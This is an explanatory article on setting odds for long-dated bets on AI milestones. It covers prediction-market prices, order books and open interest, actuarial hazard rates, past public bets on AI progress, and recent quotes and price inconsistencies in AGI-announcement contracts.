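# Pricing long-dated bets on AI milestones with prediction markets and actuarial tables

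## What does it mean to price a long-dated bet on AI?

A long-dated bet on AI is an agreement to pay money years from now, depending on whether AI has reached a stated milestone by then. The milestone may be a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), an announcement of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or, as in one 2026 bet, explosive economic growth. Pricing the bet means choosing the odds. Nobody can calculate these odds directly, as they could for a roll of dice, so bettors have to get them another way. They can use the price from a prediction market, where people trade claims on future events. Or they can reason as actuaries do when they set insurance premiums, starting from how often something has happened in similar cases.

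### From odds to probability and back

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 Ann bets Ben that an AI system will pass a written test of AGI before the end of 2033. They agree on odds of 4 to 1 against, so Ann stakes $100, Ben stakes $400, and the winner takes the $500.

If the chance of a pass is p, Ann gains $400 with probability p and loses $100 with probability 1 − p, so her average gain is 400p − 100(1 − p) = 500p − 100. This is zero when p is 20%, which can also be calculated directly from the odds as 1/(4 + 1). Odds of 4 to 1 mean a chance of one in five, not one in four, because Ann's own stake is part of the pot. Converting a probability back to odds means dividing the chance of losing by the chance of winning, so 20% gives 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, while 10% gives 9 to 1 and 50% gives even money.

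The 20% is the bet's implied probability, the chance at which it would break even before any correction. Ann and Ben may both believe the chance is something else. If Ann puts it at 50% and Ben at 5%, any odds between even money and 19 to 1 look profitable to both, and the odds they agree on depend on who bargains better.

### Contracts and order books

An exchange splits the same bet into one-dollar contracts. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts*, a guide from one of the two largest prediction markets, describes how the exchange matches a Yes buyer with a No buyer on a yes-or-no question. For each contract, the two put up exactly $1 between them, say 60¢ from the Yes buyer and 40¢ from the No buyer, and whoever is right collects the dollar at settlement. Ann's $100 would buy 500 Yes contracts at 20¢, and Ben's $400 would buy the 500 matching No contracts at 80¢. Both sides pay in advance,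 so neither can end up owing money.

The price of a contract that pays a dollar can be read as an implied probability, since a 20% chance of a dollar is worth 20¢ on average. But Kalshi's guide gives a price range of 1¢ to 99¢, so probabilities below 1% or above 99% can't be priced correctly. A contract on a milestone with one chance in a thousand, for example, should be priced at a tenth of a cent.

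Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same time with the same price in mind, so the exchange keeps a list of unfilled offers, called the order book. The highest price a waiting buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a waiting seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Kalshi's *The Orderbook* shows a book with a Yes bid of 71¢ and a Yes ask of 74¢. The same orders appear on the No side as a bid of 26¢ and an ask of 29¢, because offering to sell Yes at 74¢ amounts to offering to buy No at 26¢. Someone who bought both sides at once would pay 74¢ plus 29¢, or $1.03, for a guaranteed payout of $1. The extra 3¢ is the spread. According to Kalshi, the two prices sometimes add up to more than $1.50, in which case the book puts almost no limits on the probability.

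The number of contracts for sale at each price also matters. In the same example, 5,010 contracts are for sale at 74¢, so an order of about $3,700 would buy them all, and the next buyer would have to pay more. In a thin market, one with few traders or little money, a much smaller order would have the same effect.

Websites usually reduce the order book to one figure. Polymarket, the other large exchange, displays the midpoint, so a bid of 34¢ and an ask of 40¢ appear as 37%. Nobody can trade at 37¢ against those orders, because a buyer pays 40¢ (odds of 1.5 to 1 against) and a seller receives 34¢ (about 1.9 to 1 against). When the spread is wider than 10¢, Polymarket shows the last traded price instead, which may be old for a distant event with little trading. Anyone using a market's figure for a private bet should check the bid and the ask first.

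Open interest is the usual measure of how much money stands behind a price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets in the United States, defines it as all the contracts that traders have entered into and not yet offset. Each contract has a buyer and a seller but counts once, according to CME Group's *Volume and Open Interest Columns Explained*. Volume counts the contracts traded. If Ann and Ben placed their bet on an exchange, volume and open interest would each rise by 500. If Ann then sold her contracts to Carol, volume would rise by another 500, but open interest would stay the same because Carol would have taken Ann's place. A long-dated contract can therefore build up a high volume while a few people trade the same small positions among themselves.

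### Exchanges, play money, forecasting sites and private bets

Kalshi and Polymarket take real money but do not set odds as a bookmaker does. Cohen (2026), in *Trump administration proposes new rules on prediction markets*, explained that US law treats them as financial markets in "event contracts", closer to soybean futures than to a casino. In December 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule that limits contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). That list does not include AI milestones. But the states and the federal regulator are still in court over who governs sports contracts, which make up most of the exchanges' trading, and a seven-year contract on AI depends on the exchange surviving that dispute.

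Manifold runs on play money, called mana, and lets any user open a market on almost anything. Traders lose no bank interest by leaving mana in a question for years, but they can't use that mana on other questions in the meantime. People have long worried that play money makes traders careless. Manifold, which has a stake in the answer, cites evidence that play-money markets forecast well. The essayist Gwern, who has less of a stake, also writes in *Prediction Markets* that they are about as accurate as real-money markets, but prefers to win real money.

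Metaculus is a forecasting site that resembles a prediction market, but Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that nobody there buys shares or stakes money. Users enter probabilities, the site scores them once the outcome is known, and its headline figure is a median of the forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The figure has no bid or ask because nobody is offering to bet at it. It does avoid some of the distortions of a price, since no forecaster's money is tied up while the question is open.

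Metaculus claims that its forecasts are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Calibration can only be judged over a long record, so if Ann wins, that does not prove 20% was too low. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events to expect. If a fifth of the events on a list will happen, answering "20%" to every one is enough.

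A private bet like Ann and Ben's has none of these arrangements. They can bet on anything, in their own words and for any term, but neither can sell out early without finding a buyer. Unless they hand the stakes to a third party, Ann has only Ben's promise that the $400 will be there in 2034. When events or the wording leave the answer to a question unclear, Metaculus can resolve it as ambiguous or annul it, and nobody gets a score. Ann and Ben have $500 at stake, so they have to agree beforehand on who would get the money in that case.

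### How to read a life table

Actuaries estimate probabilities by counting. Their basic tool is the life table, which starts with 100,000 newborns and applies the death rate for each age in turn. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* lists, for each sex and age, the chance of dying within a year, the number of the original 100,000 still alive, and the average number of years left. For a man aged exactly 40, these are 0.003115, 94,727 and 38.59. So 94.7% of newborn boys reach 40, and about 3 in 1,000 of those who do will die before 41. That is 295 deaths (94,727 × 0.003115), leaving 94,432 alive at 41. The chance of surviving a longer period is the number alive at the end divided by the number alive at the start. The table shows 92,369 men alive at 47, so a 40-year-old has a 97.5% chance (92,369/94,727) of living through a seven-year bet. The table applies 2023 death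 rates to all future years, so it doesn't account for better medicine or a new epidemic.

The hazard rate of an AI milestone is the chance that it arrives in the next short period, given that it has not arrived yet. Nobody has 100,000 earlier cases to count, so any estimate of this rate depends on a judgement about which past events resemble the milestone.

### The chance, the price and the odds to accept

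Ann now has several numbers that look alike. The chance of the event is how likely an AI system is, given the evidence, to pass the test by the end of 2033. The fair price of a contract is a sum of money today, adjusted for the wait. If the chance is 20% and Ann's savings would otherwise earn 4% a year, a contract that pays a dollar in seven years if the event happens is worth about 15¢ to her. The odds she should accept depend on her own estimate of the chance, her wealth, what else she could do with the money, and who is on the other side of the bet.

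Even with no wait, a price need not equal traders' average estimate of the chance. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, studied traders who disagree and care only about average profit. Suppose they all have the same budget, and each spends all of it on whichever side looks cheap. At a price of 20¢, a dollar buys 5 Yes contracts or 1.25 No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so the numbers balance only if one trader in five buys Yes. The other four-fifths must then think the chance is below 20%. The average belief could be as low as 4% (if the No buyers all think the milestone impossible and the Yes buyers are barely above 20%) or as high as 36% (if the No buyers are barely below 20% and the Yes buyers are certain). The price is the midpoint of that range, and an observer cannot tell from it where in the range the average lies.

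Those extreme cases require traders who will bet everything on a small disagreement. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) worked through a broad class of models and found that prices are usually close to traders' average belief, though the result depends mainly on how cautious the traders are and how their beliefs are spread. This finding is more useful for an ordinary busy market, but it is less reliable for a market on a distant AI milestone with a handful of enthusiasts on one side.

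For deciding how much to stake, Gwern recommends the Kelly criterion, which gives the share of one's money to bet for the fastest long-run growth. The share is (o·e − (1 − e))/o, where o is the odds received and e is the bettor's own estimate of the chance of winning. For a contract at 50¢ that the bettor thinks has a 60% chance, the share is 20%. If Ann puts her chance at 30%, then at 4 to 1 she should stake (4 × 0.3 − 0.7)/4, or 12.5% of what she has. If she puts it at 20%, she should stake nothing, because the bet would only break even on average. However, the formula is meant for long-run growth over repeated bets, and Ann has time for perhaps half a dozen seven-year bets in a row.

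Ann should also ask why Ben is so willing to bet. Trades in these markets are usually zero-sum, as Gwern notes, so someone with no particular reason to think she is better informed than the other side has no good reason to trade. Unless Ann can name something she knows and Ben does not, she should move her 30% some way towards his estimate. The one legitimate exception is hedging, which Kalshi also mentions. If Ann would lose her job when the milestone is reached, she might sensibly accept worse odds than her estimate justifies, for the same reason that people buy fire insurance.

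Most of these differences are too small to matter over a week. They grow over a long term because the cost of waiting rises every year while the bettor's advantage stays the same. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes this cost as what the money could have earned elsewhere. A buyer who pays 20¢ for a contract and puts the chance at 25% expects to gain 5¢, whether it settles next Friday or in seven years. In a savings account at 4%, the same 20¢ would earn about 6¢ over the seven years. Kalshi and Polymarket have both begun to pay interest on open positions, which narrows the gap but may not close it. Prices on distant events do seem to be distorted. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined calibration on both exchanges and found that at long horizons, likely outcomes trade too low and unlikely ones too high.

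*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) attributes a substantial share of the apparent error in long-horizon prices to money being locked up until contracts settle. Few people want to trade a contract that settles years from now, so a wrong price can last a long time. The resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who has won, may seem clear when the bet is made but not fit what AI systems turn out to do. Metaculus has good reason to compare them to a legal contract. A bettor may also die before the bet settles, or the other side may go broke or refuse to pay. And the dollars may not be worth the same to the winner, because of ordinary inflation or because the milestone itself has changed the economy.

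## How were the odds set in earlier bets on AI, and who won?

People who bet privately on AI have rarely calculated their odds or looked up a market price first. In the best-known bets, the site running the bet required equal stakes, one side set the odds in an open offer, or the two sides bargained over them. The people betting on fast progress have won so far, but only the shorter bets have reached a result. In the table, the first name listed for each bet is the person betting on AI.

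| Bet | Agreed | Stakes (for AI / against) | Break-even chance | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil v Kapor, Turing test | 2002 | equal, $20,000 in all | 50% | 2029 | open |
| Yudkowsky v Christiano, maths gold medal | 2022 | reputation only | none (16% v 8% stated) | 2025 | AI reached gold in 2025; no known formal concession |
| Tomás B. v Barnett and Besiroglu, seven milestones | 2022 | $500 / $500 | 50% | 1 January 2026 | sceptics conceded in 2023 |
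| Helm-Burger v Barnett and Besiroglu, same milestones | 2022 | $1,500 / $500 | 75% | 1 January 2030 | sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett v Caplan, exam grades | 2023 | $500 / $500 | 50% | 30 January 2029 | open, Caplan far behind |
| Barnett v Sanders, explosive growth | 2023 | $1,000 / $4,000 | 20% | 1 January 2043 | open |
| Barnett v Caplan, explosive growth | 2023 | $500 / $2,000 | 20% | 1 January 2043 | open |
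| Karnofsky v Caplan, boom or collapse | about 2024 | $1,000 / $5,000 | 17% | end of 2044 | open |

### Even money and posted offers

In the Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a computer and a person and try to tell which is which. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, and published the rules at the start in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). The $20,000 goes to a charity on the winner's side (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Bets site, which hosts the bet, requires equal stakes, so the implied probability of 50% is very weak evidence of what either man believed. Kurzweil presumably thought a pass more likely than not, but Kapor could have put the chance at 45% or at 1%.

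The bet is still open. In September 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Two months earlier, traders in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him 60%. The Manifold question pays only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that Kurzweil has won, so some of the gap may reflect doubt that anyone will hold the formal test in time.

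Bryan Caplan, an economist known for his public bets, and Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, chose to bet at even money. ChatGPT had just scored a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Barnett bet $500 that an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan used a base rate, writing in *AI Bet!* that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time. Barnett argued from the trend, pointing out in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that software could barely understand English ten years earlier, so a D was remarkable progress.

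Neither argument set the odds. Caplan later wrote that he had expected "a 50/50 A/B mix by 2029". If each of six exams had an even chance of an A, independently of the others, the chance of five or more would be 7 in 64, or 11%. That would justify odds of about 8 to 1, and Caplan got even money. (The exams would not be independent, since one AI would sit them all, so his real estimate should have been somewhat higher.)

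The forecast failed within three months. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave GPT-4 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. He admitted that base rates had "clearly failed" him but did not concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. GPT-4 might have done well because it had seen the published answers, though friends assured Caplan it had not. That explanation became harder to believe after GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on a new exam, which Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Caplan wrote in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett seemed likely to win.

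A year before the exam bet, Barnett had bet against rapid AI progress. In April 2022, a forum post claimed a better than 30% chance that dangerously capable AI was three to seven years away. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in which they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen. The list included high scores on three benchmarks, a billion-dollar training run, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could do the dishes, and a Tesla that drove 100,000 miles without a major mistake. They offered even money to 2026, or 3 to 1 in their own favour to 2030. One person took each offer.

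Helm-Burger, who took the 2030 bet, had to put up $1,500 to win $500, so he needed a chance above 75% to expect a profit. Some readers objected that this hardly tested a claimed 30% chance of AGI. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that their milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should think the milestones much more likely. Their answer is reasonable, but it means the odds aren't anyone's estimate of the chance of AGI. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but took it because at 3 to 1 he needed only a 25% chance of winning, and he thought he had more than that.

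Soon afterwards, AI scores on MATH, one of the three benchmarks, jumped. Barnett looked at the problems for the first time and found many of them simple. He cut his chances of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the break-even points. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded in December. In March, nobody could say that two milestones had definitely been met, and Barnett said he had not lost yet. Later events supported his concession. By 2025, the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met, though the robot and Tesla milestones had not. In his retrospective, Barnett called the bet a bad one even for someone expecting slow progress, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen where the scores were heading.

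### Splitting the difference

When both sides state a probability, they can calculate odds that treat them alike. Suppose Ann gives a milestone a 40% chance, Ben gives it 10%, and the winner takes a $100 pot. If they agree on an implied probability q, Ann stakes 100q dollars and Ben stakes the rest. By her own estimate, Ann expects to collect $40, for a gain of 40 − 100q dollars. By his, Ben expects to collect $90, for a gain of 90 − 100(1 − q), or 100q − 10 dollars. Both expected gains are positive for any q between 10% and 40%.

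| Odds against the milestone | Implied probability | Ann expects to gain | Ben expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | $30 | $0 |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | $20 | $10 |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | $15 | $15 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 40% | $0 | $30 |

At the midpoint of 25%, each expects to gain $15, though they can't both be right, since whatever one wins the other loses. Their expected returns also differ. Ann expects $15 on a stake of $25, a return of 60%, while Ben expects $15 on $75, or 20%. If both had to lock up their stakes for seven years, Ben would expect to earn 2.6% a year and might prefer a savings account.

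The rule also rewards bluffing. If Ann says 20% instead of 40%, the midpoint falls to 15% and her expected gain rises to $25. But if she claims less than 10%, Ben will wonder why she wants to bet on the milestone.

None of the cash bets in the table seems to have used this method, but a forum user proposed it for another bet. Two other users had put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 39% and 5%, so the proposal was to use the midpoint of 22%, with stakes of $22 against $78. The sceptic accepted. The believer saw little point, because he expected that if he won he would be dead or not need the money. The same problem led Caplan to pay his opponents in advance in his bets on human extinction, which he described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

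Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, made a bet that used both of their probabilities, without choosing a number between them. They disagreed about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school students, by 2025. Theirs is the only bet here that began with a crowd forecast. Someone pointed out that the Metaculus forecast was about 8%, and Yudkowsky replied that his was at least 16%. Christiano started at 4%. He then reviewed ten past Olympiads and judged that an impressive theorem-proving program might win gold in two, would find four tough and would probably fail in the other four. He raised his estimate to 8%, partly because the program would get several attempts.

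Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a bet with Yudkowsky in which the stake is credibility. If an AI wins gold, an observer who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, because Yudkowsky gave that outcome a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. If no AI does, the observer should give Christiano about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky, because Christiano gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. Bluffing doesn't help, because each man earns credit according to the number he stated. Christiano therefore urged Yudkowsky to state a higher probability beforehand if he believed one. A commenter thought doubling was far too much for two people who had barely studied the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

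In July 2025, an OpenAI researcher announced a gold-level result. Some readers thought Yudkowsky had won and others that he nearly had, partly because the deadline was loose. In a comment under Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano noted that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes said "end of 2025" and sometimes before the 2025 contest. Christiano does not seem to have conceded formally, but on any ordinary reading Yudkowsky won. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. According to *hurtling through 2026*, the models that won gold in 2025 all failed to solve it, so he was right to distinguish winning gold from solving the hardest problem.

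### Haggled odds

The bets on economic growth all have unequal stakes, and the bettors published the terms but not why they chose those ratios. Barnett and Ted Sanders agreed to their bet on Twitter in 2023, and Caplan reproduced the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if world output or world energy consumption in any year before 2043 exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. He staked $1,000 against Sanders's $4,000, and both sums grow in line with an index fund.

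Caplan then took the same side as Sanders at the same 4 to 1 odds, but without the energy clause. This gave him a slightly better deal, because Barnett had one way to win instead of two. Caplan said he bet because regulation and other bottlenecks would stop output from more than doubling in a year. But Barnett needs growth of only 30% to win, though even that would be extraordinary.

Crowd estimates of the bet's odds differed widely. In September 2025, the 43 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave Caplan an 85% chance, which leaves Barnett 15%. Two months earlier, Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* put the chance of the growth Barnett needs to win at 45%. Before any growth in the fund, Caplan's side of the bet has an expected gain of $125 at Metaculus' odds and an expected loss of $625 at Manifold's.

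Caplan's next opponent was Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that they spent about a month on the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in some year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. These stakes imply a one-in-six chance that Karnofsky wins. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, so Karnofsky could win through a long boom without growth reaching 30% in any single year.

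Karnofsky checked history and conceded that his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. He bet anyway because he expects AI to do something unprecedented. He and Caplan could not have derived their odds from that record, because with a base rate of zero, no finite odds would have been long enough for Karnofsky. They seem to have spent at least part of the month of bargaining on the wording, and Karnofsky let Caplan judge the bet's result. The newest growth bet, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), also set odds of 4 to 1.

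### How little the results show

The sceptics have lost or are losing every bet that has come close to a result. This record is less impressive than it looks, partly because someone who bets on a milestone can win as soon as it happens, while a sceptic has to wait for the deadline. Suppose a hundred pairs made the Barnett–Sanders bet, and the true chance of explosive growth by 2043 was exactly 20%. Five years in, every settled bet would have gone to the believers, even though 80 of the sceptics could expect to win in the end.

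The early results are also correlated. Yudkowsky's bet was entirely about the Olympiad gold medal, which was also one of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones. The same improvement in language models led to both the medal and the exam grades, so someone who underestimated it would have lost all these bets through a single mistake.

Even if the bets were independent, it would take many of them to test a forecaster's calibration. If someone calls events 20% likely, it takes 64 of them to measure how often they happen with a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 8%, as Christiano did, the event still happens about once in every twelve or thirteen such forecasts.

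When his record stood at 20 wins out of 20, Caplan repeated on Econlib an earlier claim that someone who wins 10 or 14 bets in a row "almost certainly has superior knowledge". His streak probably does show that he knew more than the people who bet against him. But he chose the bets, often at even money against people who had said something rash. If he had a 95% chance of winning each bet, he would win all 20 about a third of the time. His record can't show whether he was well calibrated, because it contains only wins and losses, with no probabilities to check.

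Public bettors are also unusual because they have strong enough opinions to bet, want people to know it, and have found someone who disagrees just as strongly. Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer to counter a post they thought alarmist, and one reader complained that $1,000 was too little to show they were serious. People who roughly agree don't bet against each other, so the odds in the table come from the extremes of opinion. Barnett or Caplan is a party to six of the eight bets, so the odds also come from very few people.

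## What do markets quote on AI milestones, and how much money stands behind the quotes?

Anyone with an account can trade on a prediction market, so its prices should draw on more opinions than a private bet does. In 2026 the markets offered prices on an AGI announcement, with deadlines as late as the end of 2030. But traders in some of these contracts held less than $1,000 in total, less than Barnett and Caplan staked on exam grades.

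### The quotes

Kalshi has two price ladders, or sets of contracts on the same event with successive deadlines, for AGI. Contracts on one pay if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, and contracts on the other pay if any company does. In early 2026, Octagon AI, a site that analyses Kalshi's markets, listed Yes contracts on the OpenAI ladder at 16¢ for an announcement before 2027, 28¢ for one before 2028 and 48¢ for one before 2030. The No contracts cost 85¢, 73¢ and 57¢, so the spreads were 1¢, 1¢ and 5¢.

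*When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where the crypto wallet Solflare offers Kalshi's contracts, showed the three deadlines at 15%, 26% and 44% on 3 April. By mid-June, sites that collect prices from the exchanges showed the nearest deadline at about 5%.

Prices on the any-company ladder rose over the same months. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) gave 56% for an announcement before 2029, 57% before 2030 and 62% before 2031, as of 28 March. The figures on 8 June were 64%, 71% and 73%, according to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*

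Polymarket's main contract on AGI pays if OpenAI announces before 2027 that it has achieved AGI. Around December 2025, the reporter Rocket Drew found in *When Will We Reach AGI* that Kalshi and Polymarket both put the chance of an OpenAI announcement in the coming year between 11% and 15%. The Polymarket price was 14¢ (14%) on 18 May 2026, according to Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, and about 13% in mid-June.

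Manifold's play-money markets are mostly about whether AGI will exist, rather than whether a company will announce it. In *AGI When?*, traders bet on the year in which an AI will be able to pass a demanding Turing test, and in December 2025 the expected year was 2032. At about the same time, Drew reported even odds of AGI by around 2036 on Manifold, presumably from a different question. *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* stood at 50% in May 2026.

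| Contract | Site | Latest quote | Date | Spread, when known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Kalshi | about 5% | mid-June 2026 | 1¢ (early 2026) |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | Kalshi | 26% | 3 April 2026 | 1¢ (early 2026) |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | Kalshi | 44% | 3 April 2026 | 5¢ (early 2026) |
| Any company announces AGI before 2029 | Kalshi | 64% | 8 June 2026 | 9¢ (April) |
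| Any company announces AGI before 2030 | Kalshi | 71% | 8 June 2026 | 8¢ (April) |
| Any company announces AGI before 2031 | Kalshi | 73% | 8 June 2026 | – |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | about 13% | mid-June 2026 | about 1¢ (May) |
| AGI demonstrated before 2030 | Manifold | 50% | 9 May 2026 | none |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test | Manifold | expected year 2032 | 14 December 2025 | none |

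The expected year calculated from a market can be too early if the last answer also covers later years. A trader commenting on Manifold's Turing test question asked whether its last answer, 2049, did this, and someone replied that it was a key question they hadn't thought of. If the market implies a 10% chance of 2050 or later, and the average date in those cases would be 2080, counting them all as 2050 makes the expected year three years too early.

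All the quotes in the table are also out of date. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a product briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that the head of the largest AI chip company agreed five days later. Whether remarks like these trigger a payment depends on each contract's wording, but a price from June can't reflect them.

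### The money

People bet heavily on AI questions that will be settled soon. Drew reported nearly $10 million of bets on a single OpenAI model release. Polymarket's contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock-market listing had reached $6 million by 28 October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). Elections attract far more money. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* put the total staked on the November midterms at over $1.4 billion.

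Contracts on AGI are tiny by comparison. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2025 had a total volume of $358,000 from 1,000 traders and 5,290 transactions, an average of $68 per transaction, according to Struct, a site that lists individual trades. Trading in the 2026 contract came to $10 in the 24 hours before Orrery's snapshot in May. The price rose half a point over that period, probably because someone changed an unfilled order.

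Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists several trades from one day in May 2026. One trader bought about 15 Yes contracts for $1.88 and sold the same number for $1.61 within the hour, apparently in that order, losing 14% to the spread and fees. The account that bought them at 11¢ had also bought 56 contracts at that price about sixteen hours earlier, so the market's bid that day may have come from one person.

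Volume can also rise when traders close their positions. Shortly before the 2025 contract expired, one trader sold 1,750 Yes contracts at 0.1¢ each while another sold 1,750 No contracts at 99.9¢ each, giving up $1.75 in total to sell slightly early. Each pair of Yes and No contracts is worth $1, so the exchange could cancel all 1,750 pairs and pay both traders. The trade raised volume but reduced open interest.

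Open interest is therefore the better guide to how much money is at stake. On 21 April 2026, it was about $855 in Kalshi's any-company contract for "before 2029" and about $1,474 in the one for "before 2030".

### A ladder in the wrong order

On that day the "before 2029" contract had a bid of 56¢ and an ask of 65¢. The "before 2030" contract had a bid of 54¢ and an ask of 62¢. The midpoints imply probabilities of 60.5% and 58%, which can't both be right. Any announcement made before 2029 is also made before 2030, so the later contract must be at least as likely to pay out.

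In a busy market, someone would make money by correcting these prices. They would buy the contract that looks too cheap, Yes on "before 2030" at 62¢, and sell the one that looks too expensive, Yes on "before 2029" at 56¢. Selling that Yes is the same as buying No at 44¢, so the pair costs $1.06.

| When a company first announces AGI | Yes on "before 2030" pays | No on "before 2029" pays | Total |
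|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| During 2029 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The trader pays $1.06 for a guaranteed $1 and profits only if the announcement falls in 2029, so the trade is a bet on that one year, with a break-even chance of 6%. Someone who put the chance at 10% would expect to gain 4¢ on $1.06, or 3.8%, but might have to wait until 2029 for any money, and would probably earn more from a savings account.

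A patient trader could try to avoid paying the spread by bidding 55¢ for "before 2030", just above the current best bid, and asking 64¢ for "before 2029", just below the current best ask. If both orders were filled, the pair would cost 55¢ plus 36¢, or 91¢, for a guaranteed dollar by early 2029. The return is about 3.5% a year, or more if the announcement comes sooner, before fees and any interest from the exchange. Even a trade as large as the smaller contract's entire open interest would make a profit of $77. If only one order were filled, the trader would be left with an ordinary bet on AGI.

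A ladder gives a certain profit only when the bid for the earlier deadline exceeds the ask for the later one by more than the fees, so midpoints in the wrong order don't prove that a trader has made a mistake.

The ordering can still improve the estimate. If the bid and ask are treated as limits, the chance of an announcement is between 56% and 65% for "before 2029" and between 54% and 62% for "before 2030". Any announcement before 2029 is also before 2030, so the first chance can't exceed 62% and the second can't be below 56%. Both must therefore be between 56% and 62%, which is narrower than either spread, and the chance of a first announcement during 2029 is at most 6%.

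On 28 March, PredictMarketCap showed another inconsistency in the ladder, with 51% for an announcement before April 2028 and 48% for one before July 2028. The spread could explain this, and so could old trades. If the last buyer of the April contract paid 51¢ a week ago and the last buyer of the July contract paid 48¢ today, a site that displays last prices will show the April contract above the July one, even if every trader's beliefs make sense.

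Some ladders have prices in the right order but still imply odd hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that the event happens between two deadlines if it hasn't happened by the first. To calculate it, subtract the earlier deadline's price from the later one's, then divide by the chance that the event hasn't happened by the earlier deadline. Solflare's figures for 8 June give the any-company ladder a hazard rate for a first announcement of 19% in 2029 (7/36) and 7% in 2030 (2/29). A fall of almost two-thirds in a year is hard to explain, and is more likely to be noise. If each price could be off by 4 points either way, the 2-point gap between the last two deadlines could be anything up to 10 points.

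The OpenAI ladder implied steadier yearly chances in April. Its prices of 15%, 26% and 44% imply a 13% chance for 2027 (11/85) and about 13% a year over 2028 and 2029. That consistency makes the ladder more believable, though it may only mean that one trader used a spreadsheet to set all the prices.

### Two prices for one announcement

In mid-June, the quotes for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 were about 5% on Kalshi and 13% on Polymarket, a gap that appears to offer a riskless profit. A trader could buy Yes on Kalshi for 5¢ and No on Polymarket for 87¢. The pair costs 92¢ and pays $1 by the end of the year whatever OpenAI does, a return of almost 9% in about six and a half months.

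The earlier quotes make the gap look stranger. Drew found similar prices on the two exchanges in December 2025. Kalshi was still at 15% in early April, and Polymarket was at 14% in mid-May. Kalshi's price must then have fallen by two-thirds in about ten weeks, while Polymarket's hardly moved.

The 5¢ price may have been the last sale, not one at which anyone could still trade. If the cheapest seller on Kalshi now wanted 10¢ and Polymarket's No cost 88¢, the pair would cost 98¢, and fees could take the remaining 2¢. The amounts available were also small. Making $100 at 8¢ a pair takes 1,250 pairs, and the trades that Struct lists from May were for 15 and 56 contracts. Traders also need access to both exchanges, and Polymarket's international site sends US customers to a separate site, which may not offer the same contract.

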